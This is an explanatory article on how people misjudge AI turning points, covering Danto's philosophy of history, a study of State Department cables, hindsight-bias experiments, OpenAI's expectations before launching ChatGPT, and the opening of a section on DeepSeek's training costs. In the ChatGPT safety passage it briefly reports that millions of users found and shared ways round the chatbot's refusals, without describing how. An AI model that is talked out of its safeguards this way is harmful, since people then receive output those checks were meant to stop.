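# How participants misjudge AI turning points as they happen

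## What it means to recognise a turning point as it happens

A turning point in artificial intelligence (AI) is an event after which some stated quantity follows a markedly different course. The quantity may be capability (what the systems can do), use (how many people rely on them, and for what), prices (of computing, shares or access to a model) or policy. People who build, fund, regulate or work with AI try to spot turning points early because budgets, research plans and laws depend on them. They have sometimes dismissed important events or announced revolutions that did not happen.

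Anyone who claims a turning point has to specify the quantity that changed, since one event can change one trend without affecting another. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of people using a language model rose sharply, although the underlying model was similar to ones the company already offered developers. The release was a turning point in use but not in capability. An engineer who was unimpressed by the technology that week and a teacher who expected trouble with homework could both have been right.

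Participants are people whose own decisions affect an event or respond to it: developers, their rivals, investors, officials and professional users. A group's recognition lag is the time between an event becoming public and that group treating it as important. The lag for one event can differ between groups. Programmers may change their habits within days of a release, while shareholders take a month and a ministry takes a year. Measuring a lag requires a visible sign that the group has changed its mind, such as a new order for servers, a move in prices or a rewritten plan.

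### Ways of being wrong

An underestimate is a judgement, made at the time, that an event would matter much less than it did. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance of mattering did not necessarily underestimate it if it did matter, since one in ten such events should. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, a claim made at the time that an event was a turning point, which later evidence does not support.

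Misattribution is a subtler mistake, in which people see that something important has happened but name the wrong cause, model or date. Suppose the cost of running a model halves in March, and investors credit a new chip when the saving came from a software change the previous autumn. They have noticed the fall in cost, but they will spend the next year watching chip launches and miss the next software change.

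Commentators who raise alarms more readily tend to miss fewer turning points but raise more false alarms, so assessing them takes two ratios. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and it is low for a commentator who calls every product launch historic. Recall is the share of important events for which an alarm was raised, and it is zero for a commentator who never raises one. Neither ratio detects misattribution, because an alarm raised in the right month for the wrong reason still counts as correct.

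### Danto's argument that nobody could do it

Philosophers of history asked long ago whether anyone could score well on both ratios. The American philosopher Arthur Danto first gave the best-known negative answer in a 1962 article. The article became a chapter of his book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) (Roth, 2012, *The Pasts*). His argument has five steps.

1. Historians describe events by what came of them. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes something that happened in 1618, but it also refers to the end of the war in 1648. Danto called this a narrative sentence: it refers to at least two events separated in time and describes only the earlier one.
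2. A narrative sentence is true only if the later event takes place. Plenty of people could watch the fighting start in 1618. Nobody could watch the Thirty Years War start, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.
3. Now imagine an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds, and who writes all of it down at once.
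4. The chronicler's entry for 1618 will record that Protestant nobles threw two imperial governors out of a window in Prague, the act that set off the war. It will not record that they started a war of thirty years, since that depends on events still to come.
5. But the historical significance of an event is exactly what narrative sentences express. So complete knowledge of the present would still leave out the significance of the present.

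Danto also gave a more everyday example, which van den Akker discusses in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025). A neighbour can see Jones planting a rose but not planting a prize-winning rose, because the judges have not met yet. As Roth puts it, the list of things true of a given moment can keep growing after that moment has passed.

"Turning point", like "prize-winning", describes something partly by what happened later. Calling a product launch a turning point in prices is a claim about both the launch and prices over the following months or years. On launch day the phrase can only be a forecast, however confidently people use it.

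Danto's argument still allows for reasonable forecasts, as van den Akker shows with Danto's own book. In 1965 a reader might have had decent grounds for predicting that the book would become a classic. Those grounds would have differed from the evidence a reader could have had for calling it a classic by 1985, when a publisher reissued it.

Haddock argues in *Danto's Dialectic* (2008) that knowing an event's significance requires knowing what comes later, but that the knower need not live later unless nobody can know the future at all. Danto's two arguments that nobody can are weaker than the rest of his case. The first is that statements about the future are not yet true or false. Haddock replies that a speaker can restate "Argentina will invade" as "Argentina invades at some time after 10 December 1980", and that it is at least controversial whether a claim dated this way lacks a truth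 value. The second is that people can act to make predictions about them false, and a belief that somebody could so easily upset is not knowledge. Haddock finds a version of this plausible but narrow, since most of the future is not in anyone's power to change. Danto therefore established limits on historical foreknowledge but did not show that it is impossible.

Participants in AI development seem able to change the events they predict by making their predictions known. A laboratory that learns when a rival expects its next release can bring the date forward, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on when an eclipse happens.

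A recent preprint, *What did Danto show?*, accepts the argument but denies that it applies only to history. Biologists cannot tell that a new species is forming when a population first splits, because the split counts as the start of a species only if the two halves go on diverging for many generations. The preprint says a well-informed observer can miss an event's significance for two reasons: the future may not be settled, as with the split population, or the facts may all be there but the observer lacks the concept needed to interpret them. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching for fossils in the rocks of a Welsh valley without noticing the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them, though Darwin later wrote that this evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

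The difference matters in practice because people can only wait or forecast when the future is unsettled, but when they lack a concept, somebody else may already have it. A colleague who knew about glaciers could have corrected Darwin the same afternoon. The preprint concludes that Danto's point has negligible practical importance, on the grounds that everyone knows unsettled questions must wait. This overestimates people, since politicians, journalists and company founders often declare moments historic without waiting to see what follows.

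### What happened when historians checked two million cables

If recognising a turning point on the day is a kind of forecasting, then how well people do it can be measured. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma, Shah, Connelly and Watts, 2019) does this using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Most concern routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy functions. Decades later, government historians included 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, in the official documentary record of US foreign policy for those years. The study treats each cable as a stand-in for an event, and the historians' selection as the measure of which events proved historically important.

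The team inferred how important the diplomats thought their cables were from the markings they used, because nobody in 1975 had asked them to rate the cables' historical importance. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables closely and picked out 22 pieces of metadata that suggested a cable was important or unimportant. The tag "Cherokee" meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. "Eyes only" handling and a secret classification also suggested importance, while tags for administrative business suggested the opposite. Each marking had a weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its weights.

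To judge the scores, the team used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A perfect sorter scores 1. In a sample with one unselected cable for every selected one, the diplomats' markings scored 0.86. With fifty unselected cables for every selected one, F1 fell to 0.33, and with a hundred, to 0.24. On the full collection, where unselected cables outnumbered selected ones by 1,132 to 1, it was 0.05.

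The markings were the same throughout. What changed was the amount of unimportant material in which the important cables were hiding. Some invented numbers show why this does so much damage. Take an observer who flags 80% of important events and only 5% of unimportant ones. On a balanced sample, 94% of that observer's alarms are right. At 1,132 to 1, the 5% of unimportant events swamp everything else, and about 1.4% of the alarms are right. The observer has not become any less perceptive. (The 0.86 is also a little less impressive than it looks: anyone who flagged every cable in the balanced sample would score 0.67.)

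The team also built a stand-in for Danto's ideal chronicler, a machine-learning model that used thousands of features, among them the topics of each cable's text. They trained it on the cables of 1973–78, together with the historians' later choices, and then tested it on 1979. In that year historians selected 168 cables out of 321,654. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the counts:

| Cables of 1979 | Diplomats' markings | Machine-learning model |
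|---|---|---|
| Hits (flagged and selected) | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms (flagged, not selected) | 753 | 173 |
| Misses (selected, not flagged) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 17 / 770 = 2.2% | 27 / 200 = 13.5% |
| Recall | 17 / 168 = 10.1% | 27 / 168 = 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.036 | 0.147 |

About two in every hundred cables that the markings flagged as important made the historians' selection, and the markings missed nine in ten of the cables the historians selected. These figures are generous, because the team chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Connelly attributed the excess of alarms to "a kind of narcissism of the present".

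The model's F1 score was about four times the diplomats', because it raised less than a quarter as many false alarms and found 27 of the 168 cables that historians later chose, compared with the diplomats' 17. Only 3 cables were found by both, so together they caught 41 of the 168, still under a quarter. One of the historians' choices that the model rated least promising came from a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and tagged as administrative, and it was the only one of its kind in the official volumes for those years. Historians now read it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. This resembles the case of Darwin's valley, since none of the model's 500 topics gave the subject any prominence.

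The same data also contain evidence against Danto. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, such as the Iranian Revolution, the SALT II arms treaty and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. The 2.2% precision is also about forty times better than chance, since a cable drawn at random from 1979 had about a 0.05% chance of selection. And a model with no information about events after 1979 clearly outperformed the diplomats' markings, which would be impossible if a cable's significance were undetectable at the time. Risi and Sharma acknowledge this but still judge Danto "substantively correct" on balance, because performance collapses as the number of candidate events grows, and the real world contains far more events than their archive.

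Cables are an awkward proxy for events in this study. A long negotiation produces dozens of them, and a historian who has chosen one or two representative cables has no reason to print the rest. If the model flags those, they count as false alarms. The team read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those as correct would raise its F1 to 0.24, which is still low. The official volumes also draw on memoranda and telephone transcripts, so an event could enter the record without a cable. Emily Erikson, a sociologist whom Scientific American consulted, pointed out that the study's verdict of history depends on the subjective choices of a few historians.

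The markings may be the weakest part of this evidence, since clerks used "secret" and "Cherokee" to determine how to handle a cable and who should see it. Almost all of the 25 highest-scoring false alarms were secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, which is a good reason to restrict a document even if historians will never want it. A diplomat asked directly which cables would matter in thirty years might well have done better than 2%. The exact percentages therefore should not be applied to other fields, but the effect of rarity should be, because it is arithmetic. When turning points are rare among many candidates, even a good judge will produce mostly false alarms unless they set a very strict threshold, which would make them miss some turning points.

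An observer can choose which of these errors to accept. Scientific American reported that when the researchers tuned their model to miss as little as possible, it discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those that historians had chosen. Only 1–2% of the remaining cables were among the historians' choices, too few for a list of historic events, but an archivist could still use the list to decide what to read.

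### Why memory is a poor witness

The cables are especially useful as evidence because the diplomats marked them before anyone knew how things would turn out. Most accounts of who saw what coming were given after the outcome was known. By then, people tend to think the outcome was more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two came from a therapist's case notes. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told what had happened. Four other groups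 each read a final sentence that gave a different outcome as the real one, so three of the four read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who read that an outcome had occurred rated it more likely than students who read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students who read about the Gurkha war, the mean estimated chance of a British victory was 33.8% without an ending and 57.2% for those who read that the British had won. False reports also raised estimates, with the mean for a Gurkha victory rising from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. The increase was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

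Students also disagreed about which facts mattered, depending on who they believed had won. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Students who believed the British had won thought this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it fairly irrelevant.

Fischhoff's next two experiments show that the effect is a bias and not just sensible learning from the outcome, as when a reader told that the British won infers that they might have been stronger than the passage made them sound. In one, 80 students who had read an outcome were asked to answer as they would have done without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases their estimates for the reported outcome were still higher than those of students who had not known it, by 9.2 points on average. In the other, 94 students had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had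 answered, and the guessers who knew an outcome had to set it aside. In 14 of 16 cases they credited the other students with more foresight than did guessers who had not been told an outcome. This third experiment bears directly on AI, since anyone asking today what developers or investors should have seen in some past month is in the same position as the guessers who knew an outcome.

The bias also affects how people remember their own predictions. Early in 1972, in a study of 119 people, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked participants to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they had given to things they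 now believed had happened, and lower chances to things that had not. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies the study to the agency's own analysts, who it says "rarely appear--or allow themselves to appear--very surprised".

Replications of the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replication attempts, lists three. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fair-sized effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The other two attempts, in 2024 and 2025, found no reliable difference. Those two failures have to be weighed against a very large literature, more than 800 papers by 2012, with examples from medicine, labour disputes and terrorism. The bias is probably real and common, but it would be a mistake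 to correct anybody's memory by a fixed 10 points.

Dated evidence, meaning a record made at the time such as a post, a forecast, a price or an order for servers, should therefore outrank what someone later said they had thought. Recollections are still useful, since a founder may be the only source for what people said in a meeting, but readers should know that they are recollections. People can misremember without lying. Fischhoff's students had no reputation at stake and still could not reconstruct how things had looked before they knew the outcome. Participants in AI have reputations and money at stake, and they may want to claim either foresight or surprise. An investor looks better saying "we knew all along", while the maker of a hit product has a more charming anecdote if "we had no idea it would be so big".

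Hindsight bias is unfair to people who misjudged events as they happened. It also hinders forecasting, because someone who remembers the past as unsurprising sees no reason to change how they forecast. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, raises the concern that "a seemingly surprise-free past" leads to a future full of surprises.

Dated evidence can also mislead. Public statements may be advertising or bravado, so an act that cost money, like the server order, is usually better evidence of belief than a post. A share price moves for many reasons at once. Silence proves little, since people do not write down most of what they think. The most common mistake is selecting evidence after the fact. A search through old posts will nearly always find a genuine one by somebody who called an event correctly on the day. To judge whether that person could recognise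 a turning point, a reader needs to know how many other events they called historic that year and how those turned out.

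## ChatGPT: what OpenAI staff expected in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web, free to the public, on 30 November 2022, and a million people tried it within five days. OpenAI staff have since said they did not expect this, and their surprise has become a standard example of AI developers failing to foresee a turning point in AI use that they caused. However, most of the evidence about what staff had expected comes from interviews they gave after the launch, and their accounts differ on why OpenAI released the chatbot and how low the forecasts were.

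### From a shelved chatbot to a two-week sprint

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which is based on interviews with four people who built ChatGPT. During 2022 the team connected a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's newest large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word). *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, Fortune, 2023) reports that one aim was research, because users' replies in a conversation show whether the program has understood them, and the team wanted that feedback for training.

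The first audiences were lukewarm. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference that year and got almost no reaction. The team then gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Nick Turley, the head of product, emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10% used it every day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to it about.

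So in the autumn OpenAI shelved the chatbot and tried to build specialised ones for particular professions. That went badly too, partly because the company lacked the right training data. Forbes reported in February 2023 that the specialised versions had failed to catch on even inside OpenAI, and that the company reversed course in November, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting many new people to AI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the Forbes passage in Willison (2025). In Kahn's account, Brockman described the release as close to a last resort.

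Later reporting suggests that OpenAI was also responding to a rival, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude early in 2022 and held it back for safety research. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a feature that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026, that OpenAI had at one point considered launching its own assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

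Fedus and a fellow researcher, Christina Kim, gave The Verge a different account. They said that John Schulman, a co-founder, had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both wanted an early release because they thought it important to get AI into people's hands. Altman could have given an order and Schulman could also have cast the deciding vote, but the motives in the two accounts are harder to reconcile. The motives matter here because a company that hurries to beat a rival presumably believes it has something to gain by releasing first.

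There is decent evidence that rivalry was a motive. The New York Times reported it within about three months of the launch, and Willison concluded from the article that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed the board about releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and wanted to do it "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability AI was the company behind Stable Diffusion). The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison reproduces the passage. It concerns a different product, so it shows only that Altman was thinking about being first that autumn. The only evidence for the rumours about Anthropic is the word of Reuters's four sources, given three and a half years later.

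### What OpenAI wrote at the time

Very little public evidence from the time shows what OpenAI staff expected. The main piece is the announcement of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), which did not include a forecast of how many people would use it. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an existing model that followed written instructions. It had fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI said the free "research preview" was meant to find out the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. It listed five limitations, starting with plausible-sounding wrong answers, and ran a contest with up to $500 in credits for useful feedback.

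Altman's posts that day were bolder. Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think," and predicted that people would get what they wanted from a computer by talking to it, even as their requests grew more complicated. At least one person at OpenAI therefore expected language interfaces to be important, but the prediction was about a type of interface and included no date or number. In the same thread, Altman described ChatGPT itself as an early demo with a lot of limitations and "very much a research release".

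Only the "research preview" part of the famous phrase "low-key research preview" appears in OpenAI's announcement. "Low-key" comes from accounts of how staff talked among themselves, and those accounts agree with each other. The Atlantic's third-anniversary article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI told staff not to treat the release as a product launch, and that some of them worried about rushing out something unfinished.

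Two facts about the launch can serve as evidence of what staff expected, in place of written forecasts. First, the team had to cancel Thanksgiving to meet the launch date, which was also shortly before the Christmas holidays. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that nobody who expected a big deal would have chosen that week. He was speaking from memory, but the date itself is on record. Second, the site crashed within hours, when users in Japan found it while the researchers were asleep. OpenAI had not set aside enough computing power for the demand it got, whatever anyone now remembers predicting.

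### The betting pool, in two versions

The best-known evidence of low expectations is a betting pool that The Atlantic reported in November 2023, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. According to one employee, some of those who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

The Verge retold the story a year later with different details. In this version, employees guessed the number in a poll on the company's Slack, and most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested it might reach a million, and others called that wildly optimistic.

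The Atlantic and The Verge disagree on whether the highest guess was 100,000 or a million users. Perhaps the million was a remark in the discussion and not a bet, or there were two polls, or someone misremembered. The Atlantic attributes its account to a single employee, while The Verge doesn't attribute its account to anyone specific. The original Slack thread would settle the question, but neither outlet printed it. Both say the usual guess was in the tens of thousands. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, which is 20 to 100 times the guesses in The Verge's range.

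The lesson depends on which version is right. If the highest guess was 100,000, everyone in the pool was too low by a factor of at least ten. If somebody suggested a million, then one person was about right and the rest talked them down. That person may have shown foresight, though when guesses vary widely enough, one will usually be close by luck.

People also read too much into a pool like this. It records each person's best guess, but not how likely they thought a hit was. Someone who guessed 30,000 users might still have seen a one-in-twenty chance of reaching a million, which would have made a quick, low-effort release a sensible gamble. This would explain how a company could expect so little from a product and still hurry to release it.

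The earliest recollection that includes a number is Altman's. At an investors' event on 12 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, he said he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". A tenth of a million users is 100,000, the top bet in The Atlantic's version. The match may be a coincidence, because Altman was talking loosely, about hype as much as users. But by his account, even he, who had called language interfaces a big deal, underestimated the response to ChatGPT by about a factor of ten.

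### How many people came

Nobody seriously disputes OpenAI's own figure of one million users in five days, but the figures for early 2023 vary widely. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer app ever, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after the launch. In February, Forbes guessed in *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* that ChatGPT had somewhat over five million users.

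Willison thought the Times figure much more reliable, because the 100 million came from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*, also credits Similarweb with the 100 million, describing it as the number of people who had visited the site within two months. Some arithmetic supports Willison. Five million visits a day is about 155 million a month, which works out to about one and a half visits each for 100 million people, or about five each for 30 million. Five visits each sounds more like a product that people kept returning to even when it was down. But many people may have looked once out of curiosity, so this doesn't refute the higher figure.

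The Forbes estimate was almost certainly far too low. By March 2023, 14% of American adults, or roughly 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT, according to a Pew Research Center poll.

In November 2023 OpenAI began publishing its own count of weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. Altman gave the first figure, 100 million, on 6 November, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2023). *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists most of the later figures. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the latest, 1.2 billion, in an interview on 2 November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

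| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million | people who had tried it | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | monthly users | UBS, an estimate |
| Late January 2023 | over 30 million | users | The New York Times, two informants |
| February 2023 | over 5 million | users | Forbes, an estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
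| August 2024 | 200 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 400 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | weekly users | OpenAI |

Demand for ChatGPT seems easy to overestimate as well as underestimate. OpenAI later set an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025 and missed it. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, reported that the company reached 900 million in February 2026 and announced the billion only at the end of July. Growth had slowed as Google and Anthropic took customers.

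OpenAI staff had misjudged the demand for ChatGPT before the launch, but they recognised it almost as soon as it appeared. Fedus remembered the launch meeting as quiet and said the realisation that "this is big" came the next day. By 7 December Fortune was running a headline about the technology's "breakthrough moment". Within two months Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Microsoft had announced an investment of up to $10 billion. Recognition took about a day for the team, a week for the business press and weeks for the largest rivals and investors.

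### Right about the model, wrong about the demand

In November 2022, OpenAI staff thought ChatGPT's model was a modest step beyond what the company already sold. They also expected few people to rush to use it.

The first judgement holds up well. In March 2023 Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review interviewed four of the people who built ChatGPT. In the resulting article, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven 2023), Schulman said that the new model did not differ much from its predecessors on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Both were speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded, but they played down the technology even though OpenAI had a commercial reason to promote it. Their accounts also match the announcement, in which OpenAI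 said it had used the same training method as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data.

Staff who trusted benchmark scores were largely right, but not entirely. The scores were a decent measure of capability but missed part of what made ChatGPT pleasant to use. OpenAI's announcement compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described him enjoying his visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit anyway. Fedus told Heaven that the added conversational data had "a big positive impact", and Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at working out what a user wanted, which standard benchmarks hardly measured.

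The second judgement was badly wrong, and it was partly a mistake about which release would matter. Brockman wrote on the first anniversary that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. On this account, staff foresaw a big public reaction to their work, but they expected it three and a half months later than it came and thought a jump in capability would set it off. The claim rests on Brockman's memory, though it fits the reported plan to launch the assistant together with GPT-4.

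Both judgements seem to have come from the same assumption that public interest would rise in step with what the models could do. This is a natural belief for engineers who spend their days comparing models. The number of users then grew by orders of magnitude while benchmark scores barely changed.

### Why they expected so little

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, blamed familiarity, telling Heaven that staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them. Familiarity must be part of the explanation, but if it were the main one, outsiders should have been impressed as soon as they saw a chatbot. The audience at Microsoft's conference had already seen one and had been unimpressed, and most of the 50 friends and relatives who tried the prototype had not started using it daily.

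The private test was the only real evidence anyone had about demand. Five of the 50 testers, or ten per cent, used the chatbot daily. Two of Kim's friends, both company founders, were on it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The group was too small to show whether the chatbot would be a hit, and its makers have interpreted the test both ways. Brockman said in January 2023 that testers had not embraced the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped. In March Fedus said that the test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. By 2024, when everyone knew how ChatGPT had turned out, the team regarded the five daily users as an early sign of staying power, The Verge reported.

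Later accounts give a lot of attention to the collapse of Galactica, a language model for science that Meta put online in November 2022 and quickly withdrew after it invented false research. On the first anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Fedus cited the withdrawal, which he dated to a week before the launch, as a reason for low hopes. Kim remembered the team expecting either indifference or contempt, and Galactica had met with contempt. Galactica's failure is a convincing explanation for nerves in the last fortnight before launch, but it can't explain why OpenAI had already shelved its chatbot before that, earlier in the autumn. It also seems a better reason to expect ridicule than to expect few visitors, because a mocked chatbot can still draw plenty of traffic.

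The free chat interface explains more. For most of 2022, software developers could use models of about the same ability through OpenAI's programming interface, and the general public took no notice. OpenAI then put a similar model behind a text box on a free web page, and a million people signed up. This is close to a natural experiment because capability stayed roughly constant, but several other things changed at the same time, including the dialogue training, the price and the opening of access to anyone. The 50 testers had also already had a free chat interface, so being free and having a chat interface can't have been enough by themselves.

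The testers may have struggled because they couldn't see how other people were using ChatGPT. According to Brockman, they complained that they didn't know what to say to it. Within 24 hours of the public launch, Kahn reported, a software executive had used it to debug code, a food blogger to create a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, an engineer to write a script for an episode of *Seinfeld*, and students to do their homework. Schulman remembered a Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. Each screenshot gave other people an idea of what to type, an effect that a test on 50 separate people could not have shown. This explanation is a guess, but unlike the others, it accounts for both the weak trial and the strong launch. In March 2023, Leike said of the cause, "honestly, we don't understand. We don't know."

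### What the surprise cost

The immediate result was downtime. Kim recalled that the monitoring dashboards "were just always red", and visitors often saw an error page saying that ChatGPT was at capacity. Two months later, on 28 January 2023, a Fortune headline still described the service as "down all the time". Forbes reported that OpenAI moved some of the load onto its training supercomputer and gave lower priority to long-term work such as GPT-4. The delay can't have been long, because GPT-4 came out in March, the month OpenAI had reportedly had in mind before the rush. At Musk's trial in 2026, Altman testified that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", as Lopatto reported from the courtroom.

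Altman estimated that each exchange with a user cost OpenAI a few cents, and millions of people were using ChatGPT for free. The company had expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against a loss of more than $500 million. It needed to charge users but had not set a price. In an interview that Willison quotes, Turley later described something like a panic attack over this, and said the solution was to post a Google Form with four standard pricing questions on the chat platform Discord. The result was a price of $20 a month, which many other companies copied. Turley still wonders whether a higher price would have been better for the whole industry.

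The effect on safety work is more serious. OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, opened ChatGPT to everyone on the first day. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched, according to The Atlantic. Staff and outside groups had tested the system by trying to make it misbehave, and Schulman told Heaven that in limited evaluations it had been somewhat more factual and safer than other models. But the team held it to the same standard as earlier releases because, in Agarwal's words, "we didn't think of this model as a completely new risk".

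That reasoning accounts for the model's capability but leaves out how widely it would be used. If GPT-3.5 was safe enough for the developers who already had it, and ChatGPT produced the same kinds of bad output, then the risk in any one conversation was about the same. But the total risk also depends on how many conversations there are and how many people are trying to cause trouble. Tens of thousands of users would have found some flaws, but tens of millions found ways round the refusals and shared them. They also tested the chatbot's politics, which Schulman admitted he had underestimated. Agarwal said that the scale had turned problems the team already knew about into critical ones. The team's assessment of the model was mostly sound, but because they underestimated demand, they also underestimated the total risk.

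### Whether the story flatters its tellers

People at OpenAI have told the story of their surprise often enough to print "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the launch with the large funding round OpenAI was in the middle of. The company told him the timing was a coincidence. Besides being charming, the story supports that reply, because executives who were astonished by ChatGPT's success could hardly have staged it for investors.

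Modest expectations would also help excuse OpenAI's failure to tell its board about the launch. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Not telling them was a small oversight if the launch looked trivial beforehand, but much more serious if Altman was racing a competitor to market. Toner, who saw it as one example of a longer pattern of secrecy, had an interest in the second reading, and Altman has an interest in the first.

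Even so, most of the surprise was probably real. The crashes were public, and people recalled making low forecasts, though hindsight bias would have led them to remember guessing higher. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's revenue projections. Kahn saw documents that projected $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. By then ChatGPT was famous and had passed a million users, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to make generous projections. OpenAI still underestimated demand, since by December 2024 The Verge was describing ChatGPT as a $4 billion revenue engine.

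OpenAI staff have probably exaggerated how widely they shared low expectations for ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in February 2023. A month later, Schulman said he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, though not mainstream popularity, and Fedus spoke of confidence from the private test. Both were speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded and may have remembered being more optimistic than they were. But Altman's post about language interfaces and the decision to give up Thanksgiving for a chatbot both came before that success. The evidence suggests that most people at the company expected tens of thousands of users and a few hoped for many more.

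## DeepSeek V3 and R1: a cost figure that investors overlooked for a month

The training cost that alarmed investors in January 2025 had been public for a month. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024 and put the cost of training it at under $6 million. Four weeks later, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, were slightly higher than on the day of the release. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released a second model called R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company.

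Nvidia's sales kept growing after investors panicked, so their calm during the previous month may have been the better judgment, even though the episode looks like an underestimate that they corrected late.

### What the $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip that the company had slowed down to comply with US export controls. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counted the hours these chips had worked. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

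2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

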